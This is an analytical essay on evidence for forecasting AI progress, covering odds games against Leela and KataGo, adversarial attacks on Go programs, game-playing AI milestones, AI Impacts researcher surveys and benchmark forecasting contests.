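| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 83% |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 94% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 75% |
| Jerusalem players (average rating 2166) | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
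| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 41% |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight contest, after other grandmasters and nine International Masters had failed.

Leela's strength at rook odds depended very much on the time allowed. It performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games. The slow games were still hard to win. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 90% or more.

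Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2400 and knight odds for one rated about 2600. He values rook odds at about four pawns and knight odds at about three. Extending a straight line through these estimates gives a fair handicap of about two pawns for a player rated 2800. This is a rough guess, because the line has only two points and neither is firm.

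Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the current handicap at 2.4 pawns and infers that the best human players are at least that far from optimal play. The figure seems reasonable for champions in slow games but is much too low for blitz, where top-50 players lose heavily even with an extra rook.

Leela's odds versions depend on human error, so inferences from their results to optimal play need some care. Kaufman (2025) explained that the program plays worse at odds when it searches more deeply. A deep search finds that every move loses against correct replies, so the program picks the move that would hold out longest against an engine like Stockfish. With a shallower search, it chooses moves that people find hard to answer. He therefore limited it to about 20,000 positions a move at knight odds and only 800 at queen odds.

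A person who starts a knight ahead and doesn't win must have made mistakes worth roughly a knight, so the handicap is a fair lower bound on human error in these games. But Leela steers towards positions where people go wrong, and their mistakes may cost them less in ordinary positions. The results also show little about Leela's distance from perfect chess, since a perfect opponent given an extra knight would almost certainly beat it.

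### The margin in Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts. In January 2018 Ke Jie lost with two extra stones to Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any person or program virtually every time. The programs' margin over top professionals must lie between two and nine stones, though one game is weak evidence even for the lower figure.

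Limiting a program's search is another way to handicap it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, becomes superhuman at about 64 rounds of search per move. A good home computer can do 64 rounds in a fraction of a second.

### What professionals learned from the programs

After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). If he was right, professionals with access to such programs should have had a lot to learn from them.

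Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for this learning in 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the score is 97.

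Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Excluding one move in each game, the average improvement was 0.60 percentage points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the losses simply add up, a player with the improved average would be about 18 percentage points better off by move 60 than one with the old average.

The exception was each game's novel move (the first to produce a sequence not seen before in the data), which improved more. Before the new programs, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves. Novel moves then improved by 1.12 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier.

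Professionals probably did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 40% of moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the other 60%. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games are unique by move 21. Players may have memorised shapes and ideas that they could use in new positions, but that has always been a large part of learning Go.

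A bigger weakness is that other things also changed after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a better test by Shin's group, in which players with access to the new programs improved significantly but Korean players in the army, who had no access, did not. The paper also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that average move quality rose by two percentage points in under two years, with younger players improving most.

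Professionals seem to have changed the details of their play more than its foundations. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, and found that the new programs affected those moves only modestly and briefly. The programs mostly opened the way people already did, which fits AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of standard corner sequences.

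Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension. It is high when the fates of many groups and contested areas depend on each other, so one move can affect several. Professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did.

The title credits AI with more than the data support, because the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues link the early part of the rise to Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were then much weaker than professionals, so it is hard to see what professionals would have learned from them. The spread of online play could explain the early rise equally well.

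### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search, and looked for a direction that was consistently stronger in the preferred line. They then applied two filters:

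- *Teachability.* They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. The concept passed if this student then chose the right move more often in new positions of the same kind. Selection at this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

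In one of the resulting puzzles, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance near Black's king, then retreats it to the square most players would have chosen at first. The pawn advance makes a later queen sacrifice work. White gets only a knight and a bishop for the queen and keeps developing calmly, which breaks the usual rules about material.

Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

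| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with improvement on eight concepts, no change on three and a decline on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, so with that mix of gains and losses, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. That makes the gain less than three standard errors, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

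The study also had no control group working on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it.

The low starting score of 25% is a poor guide to how much chess experts had missed, because the researchers deliberately chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A rough alternative is to count the independent directions that the network needs to represent each set of games. In one late layer it needed 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. Nobody knows how well this count tracks chess ideas, but the small difference fits the evidence from Go better than Ke Jie's remark does. Experts had most of the main ideas, but they had missed many improvements in particular positions, enough to lose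 almost every game.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo's average play is far above any professional's, but a program that loses to amateurs can beat it. Wang and colleagues trained this program, which they call an adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its move in any position, and it learned only from its own side of the games. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo without becoming good at Go in general.

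The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely, and on its own the attack would have shown little more than a quirk of scoring.

The second adversary exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late. A human player would normally see the threat and save the group.

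This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 rounds of search per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million rounds, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones. Other players repeated the attack on KataGo and several other strong programs, including Fine Art.

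These results violate the assumption behind Elo ratings that a single number can rank every player. The adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. KataGo does not meet that standard, because a person who knows the trick can beat it reliably.

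KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022. The original adversary then almost never won, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues later tested newer versions of this defence and two others. One involved training an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer.

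| KataGo's defence | Search rounds a move | Win rate of the newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against an attacker started separately | 512 | 81% |

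The network with the new design also lost to ring attacks, so the old design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may rarely encounter certain positions and so never learn to evaluate them. Gerald Tesauro had worried in 1995 that self-play in games without dice would produce blind spots of this kind.

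Attackers did win less often against the defended versions when KataGo searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make attacks require too much computing. But the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the defender's computing. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

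Exploitable mistakes should have been easy to fix in Go, since the rules are exact and a player has only a few hundred possible moves each turn. A system's average result, even one far above human level, is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

### Games with hidden information

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so a program that always made the same bet with the same hand would give its hand away. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm announced in 2019, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by self-play. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, which calculates how much better the other options at each decision would have done, then chooses those options more often. This produces a mixed strategy, in which the program bluffs only some of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's method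 would work in poker, and the successful programs did need a different one.

The poker program Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server. It then played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won about 4.8 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands. This win rate was just under two standard errors above zero, even after a statistical correction for lucky cards. Every hand started with equal stacks of chips, whereas in ordinary games players must adapt as stacks grow and shrink.

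Stratego has even more hidden information, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the game begins. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that its game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego from about 5.5 billion games of self-play. It won 84% of its games against expert players online and reached third place in the site's rankings, but it had not played a match against the strongest human player. In 2025 Ataraxos, a program trained for a few thousand dollars, clearly beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player.

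### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Video games also required speed and long-term planning. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, and a program has to make about 20,000 decisions per game. OpenAI Five learned by self-play for ten months, which gave it about 45,000 years of practice. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and banned some items that let a player control extra units. The program also received exact data about the game instead of images of the screen. When OpenAI let the public play against the program, it won 99.4% of games, but within days a few teams had found ways to beat it repeatedly.

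AI researchers had made forecasts in surveys about StarCraft II, a game in which players build economies and armies on a partly hidden map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games and then trained in a league of programs, some of which were there to expose the others' weaknesses. Each program had the equivalent of up to 200 years of practice. In January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each.

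Critics objected that AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once and, in short bursts, gave orders faster and more precisely than any person could. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. DeepMind tightened the limits on speed and vision, and by October AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. That is an excellent result, but weaker than beating the champion under equal conditions.

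### Drone racing and table tennis

AI systems cannot get unlimited, exact practice at physical skills. A robot can train in a simulator, but real air, motors and cameras never behave quite as simulated.

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, learned to fly in simulation in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator. In 2023 they reported that Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, using only its onboard camera, sensors and computer. All the races were on one indoor track that Swift had trained for, under steady light, and Swift couldn't recover from a crash, though the pilots sometimes could. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, so such wins were not limited to Swift's laboratory.

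In table tennis, a robot must also read an opponent's spin and respond within a fraction of a second. Google DeepMind's robot played 29 people in 2024 and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but none of the most advanced. It struggled with fast balls and heavy spin, and the matches used modified rules because it couldn't serve. The robot played like a decent amateur at a time when Go programs had been beating champions for eight years.

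### Chollet's argument about practice

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, used OpenAI Five as an example of how little success at a game reveals about it. The core of his formal definition is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The fraction's numerator is large when a task presents situations very different from those the system has already met. The denominator counts what the designers built into the system and how much it has practised. If someone reaches professional level at Dota 2 after 20,000 hours, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice are about 20,000 times as much. This practice also makes the numerator smaller, because fewer situations are still new. A developer can therefore raise a system's score on a task by giving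 it more practice, while its intelligence, in this sense, stays the same or even falls.

KataGo's weakness is good evidence for part of this argument. After playing millions of games, it could not handle a ring of stones that an amateur understands after one explanation. Its skill had depended on practising positions similar to the ones it met.

A system can be useful even if it learns inefficiently. A company that wants a task done cares about how well and how cheaply the finished system does it. If a simulator supplies 45,000 years of practice in ten months, and the developer can then run thousands of copies, it matters little that a person would have needed less practice. People also learn efficiently partly because they start with what evolution gave them and can draw on what their teachers know.

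Training through practice has also become cheaper. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's improvements made its training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier open programs. Ataraxos cost far less than the large game projects of 2019. Systems that learn through practice can therefore still replace experts wherever that practice is cheap.

This reply is convincing for jobs that someone can simulate or that produce a great deal of data, but it doesn't justify generalizing from games to every other field. Where each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous, as in surgery, how efficiently a system learns limits how skilled a developer can make it. Chollet's argument therefore leaves open whether machines will overtake experts, but it gives a reason to expect large differences between fields.

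### Why games lost standing as evidence

By the end of 2019, learned systems had reached professional level or better in Go, chess, poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Each result required separate training, and usually its own simulator and adjustments to the method. Another win of this kind therefore provided little new evidence to a forecaster who had already updated on AlphaGo Zero.

Language models then allowed a more direct test of breadth. Forecasters could give one system work other than games and grade the results, instead of guessing whether the method behind a game program would carry over.

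## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016–2024

In May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times, and a partly overlapping team ran a similar one in 2019. Together, the surveys show how researchers' forecasts changed as learned systems went from winning board games to writing essays and code.

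### Who answered, and what they forecast

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This strict definition excludes machines that outperform every lawyer and programmer but can't wire a house.

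For the 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a less demanding definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts went back to the original definition in 2022. In 2023 it extended the survey from two publication venues to six, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

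| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 (easier target) | 296 analysed | – | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so each date is based on answers from fewer people than the second column suggests. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about occupations.

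### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three numbers. Half of them named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, and averaged the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that HLMI exists by year $t$, the group's forecast is

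$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The published date of 2047 is the year in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's own 50% date. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 5%, the average is 45%, so the group's 50% date falls after 2050.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found some very poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. However, curves that matched every answer exactly produced almost the same group forecast.

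The choice between averaging the probabilities and taking their median matters more, especially far from the 50% point. With averaging, the chance that machines can do every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority who expect this extremely late, or never, hold the average down. Taking the median removes most of their influence. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. This caution seems right, since nobody knows whether the extreme views are wrong.

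### How the wording moves the answer

In 2023, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed with the wording of the question, though both wordings should give the same forecast. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 30% within 20 years, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts had assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should not have differed by this much. The fitted curves reach 50% at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second.

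The same effect appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The organisers don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. The effect may arise because people are influenced by the numbers in the question. Somebody who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may spread their probability across that range, while somebody who sees only percentages has to choose their own timescale.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. In 2023, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers,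 surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gives their answers equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Including the occupation answers accounts for nearly all of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. When applied to HLMI alone, the new method gives almost the same 50% date as the old one.

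One argument for combining the forecasts for tasks and occupations is that readers otherwise pick one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Still, a combined date of 2073 hides that researchers have no settled view. They also disagree with one another. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

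So the surveys are weak evidence of the year HLMI will arrive. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because the wording has stayed nearly the same and should push the answers in the same direction each time. In 2023, even respondents given the wording that produced later dates expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

### The researchers who did not reply

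In 2023 AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those it reached took part. If the other 85% held different views, the published figures could differ considerably from the views of the whole field. For example, if respondents gave an average 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and nonrespondents would have said 40%, the average for the field would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 41.5%, and the field's 50% date would be perhaps a decade later.

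*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying each respondent $50. It also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Neither career length nor citation count had a significant effect on the dates respondents forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

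Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they were slightly less likely to reply. Correcting for this would move the 2023 date a little earlier. (In 2016 the gap was much larger, with 30 years for people educated in Asia and 74 for those educated in North America.)

Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts adds that 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few left because they disliked the subject. It mostly defends the survey's figures on human extinction risk and says less about dates. The low response from industry remains the main worry, because researchers at the leading companies see new systems first. But participation bias poorly explains the changes between surveys, unless a different kind of person began to reply. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences answered much as the full sample did.

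### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, with 24 to 52 people answering for each. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The table below adds the published medians to the survey date and compares the resulting dates with what happened. Nobody ran formal tests for some of the language tasks, so those outcome dates are approximate.

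| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, if Pluribus counts |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not met by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not met as worded; AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
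| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

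Eight of these ten have median dates before the end of 2026, and five of the eight arrived on time. If the medians were accurate, we would expect about four, so the researchers did well by this count, though ten selected items are a small sample. Their forecasts for language and code were a few years too late, while those for laundry, Angry Birds and StarCraft were too early.

The Putnam forecast was wrong by 25 years. Adding it to the tally of eight would be unfair, though, because a forecast for 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if the event comes early. If language models still struggled with the contest, the forecast would remain open.

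The Go item concerns how efficiently a program learns. Respondents read that Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo a hundred million. In 2016 researchers expected closing that gap to take another 18 years, even though AlphaGo had just beaten Lee. They clearly treated playing strength and learning efficiency as separate problems, as Chollet later argued people should.

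Zhang and colleagues published a more formal score for the period up to January 2022. They added up the probabilities that the 2016 respondents had given each milestone by that date to get the number the group expected. (Ten milestones at 30% each would make three.) The total was 3.92, and two milestones had happened: Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, and DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human standard on all the Atari games. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, and one had happened.

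Neither gap is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the first total ran from one to seven, so almost any result would have been consistent with it. The count of two is also debatable, since Pluribus never entered a tournament. However, Zhang and colleagues thought several more milestones might already have been feasible, though no one had demonstrated them.

The method of combining answers also affects the score. With the averaging method, the 2016 answers gave a median of 2025 for Atari, which was five years too late. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the fitted curves' parameters, and the same answers gave late 2033, more than thirteen years too late.

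A common complaint about the 2022 survey is that its respondents placed some milestones, such as poker, years ahead when machines had already reached them. Pluribus had won at poker three years earlier. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, achieved or not, so that it could compare the surveys. The format also makes some of these late dates unavoidable. Respondents who gave dates had to say how many years remained, and nobody can answer less than zero. If nine people write zero and one writes ten, the average is a year in the future. Still, many respondents evidently did not know, or did not accept, what had been done in areas outside their own, which is a reason to give less weight to a typical researcher's date for any one task.

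### Six years of little change

Between the surveys of 2016 and 2019, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero mastered board games without human examples, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions, and OpenAI released GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to both surveys and found that the 50% date for HLMI barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Because the 2019 target was easier, the similar dates may even reflect a slight loss of confidence. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the 2016 respondents and compared the answers of 49 people who used the original definition both times. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could easily be chance.

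By 2022 GPT-3 had also appeared, and when AI Impacts repeated its survey it got a date of 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. A forecaster who learns nothing new should keep giving the same calendar year, or a slightly later one as the early chances pass without success. The researchers did roughly this, as though the victories in games had a likelihood ratio close to 1 under Bayes' rule. Alternatively, good and bad news may have cancelled out, since self-driving cars, for example, had been slower to arrive than many people hoped.

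Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys, but their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not change. The forecasts moved 29 years earlier for the Putnam contest, 25 years for a bestselling novel and 12 years for publishable mathematical theorems, even though the 2019 question set a harder test by asking when somebody would achieve the milestone in public. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's HLMI dates and their milestone dates, but each person forecast only three milestones, so a weak correlation would have been hard to detect.

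### The 13-year shift of 2023

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, about 14 months after the previous one. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Grace and colleagues tested each change separately. The figures below are averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

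| Forecast | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do the job of an AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Machines can do the job of a surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
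| Prove publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

The change in the HLMI forecast is too large to be sampling error, but its cause is much harder to establish. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released their own chatbots. Two widely signed letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have learned from the new systems that general ability was closer than they had thought. They may equally have expected the surge of interest to bring more money and faster progress, or have been influenced by their colleagues' opinions.

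The survey cannot separate these causes. Everyone in the field lived through all of the events, so no comparison group saw GPT-4 but not the letters. AI Impacts also questioned a largely new set of people each time and did not ask them why their views had changed. Measuring the effect of one system would require questioning the same researchers shortly before and after its release. The Forecasting Research Institute at least follows the same group of experts over time, in a panel that began reporting in 2025.

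The table gives some support to the chatbot explanation. The forecasts for writing and open-ended questions moved, while those for laundry and theorems did not. General excitement would probably have shifted all of them. The six-year change for surgeons doesn't fit as well, since a chatbot can't perform surgery, but the interval for that change nearly reaches zero.

The forecast date for HLMI moved a long way while the dates for some of the hardest tasks did not. This is odd because HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at every task, so it cannot arrive before they master the last one. Yet the 2023 respondents gave 2047 for HLMI and 2050 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Different people answered the two questions, which may account for a gap of three years. But the larger pattern, in both 2019 and 2023, suggests that researchers don't work out their HLMI date from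 a list of tasks. They probably judge it from a broad impression of how capable and general AI looks. Chatbots that could attempt almost any written task would change this impression more than a program that plays Go.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. This is close to the question that divided Yudkowsky and Hanson, and the median answer did not change after AlphaGo Zero or GPT-4. However, survey medians tend to stay at round numbers, so they might not reflect a modest change of opinion.

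AI Impacts surveyed the field again in 2024 and received 1,580 responses. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which gives the direction of the latest change but not its size. In 2025, Grace still described these results as forthcoming. Such a delay mattered little when the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year over six years, but after a shift of 13 years in 14 months, answers from 2024 could be badly out of date by the time they were published.

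## Exam benchmarks and forecasting tournaments, 2021–2025

From 2021, researchers also collected forecasts of how well language models would do on exams. Many of these could be scored within a year or two, whereas a forecast of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 cannot be scored for a long time.

Exams replaced matches against human champions as tests of AI because a language model has no single opponent. It attempts law, history and algebra questions in the same way, by producing text, so researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They can easily rerun the benchmark on every new model and compare the scores with human ones. Benchmarks also suit forecasting because a score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, whereas a match is either won or lost. Forecasters can spread their probability over the whole range and later check where the result landed.

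### What the tests contain

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from the humanities, social sciences and sciences, with at least 100 questions in each. People without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimates expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human candidates where figures existed and an "educated guess" elsewhere. This estimate is a composite across subjects, and no real candidate is that good at all 57.

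Guessing among four options gives 25%, and most models of the time did little better, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. GPT-3 scored 44%. If candidates guess at random on every question they can't answer, a score of $s$ percent means that they can answer a share of (s − 25)/75 of the questions. That share is 13% for the untrained people, 25% for GPT-3 and 86% for the composite expert.

Answers to MATH problems are harder to guess. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The grader checks only the final answer, such as 2/3, so good reasoning earns no credit by itself. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model scored about 7%. The paper found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial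 progress would need better algorithms.

FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI published in late 2024, consists of several hundred unpublished problems by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run computer code while it works, and it submits an answer that a program can check. When the benchmark appeared, the best models solved 2% of the problems.

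### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers.

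| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. They had not expected it to reach 50.3% until 2025.

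A 90% interval should miss one result in ten. If the four results were independent, the chance of at least two misses would be

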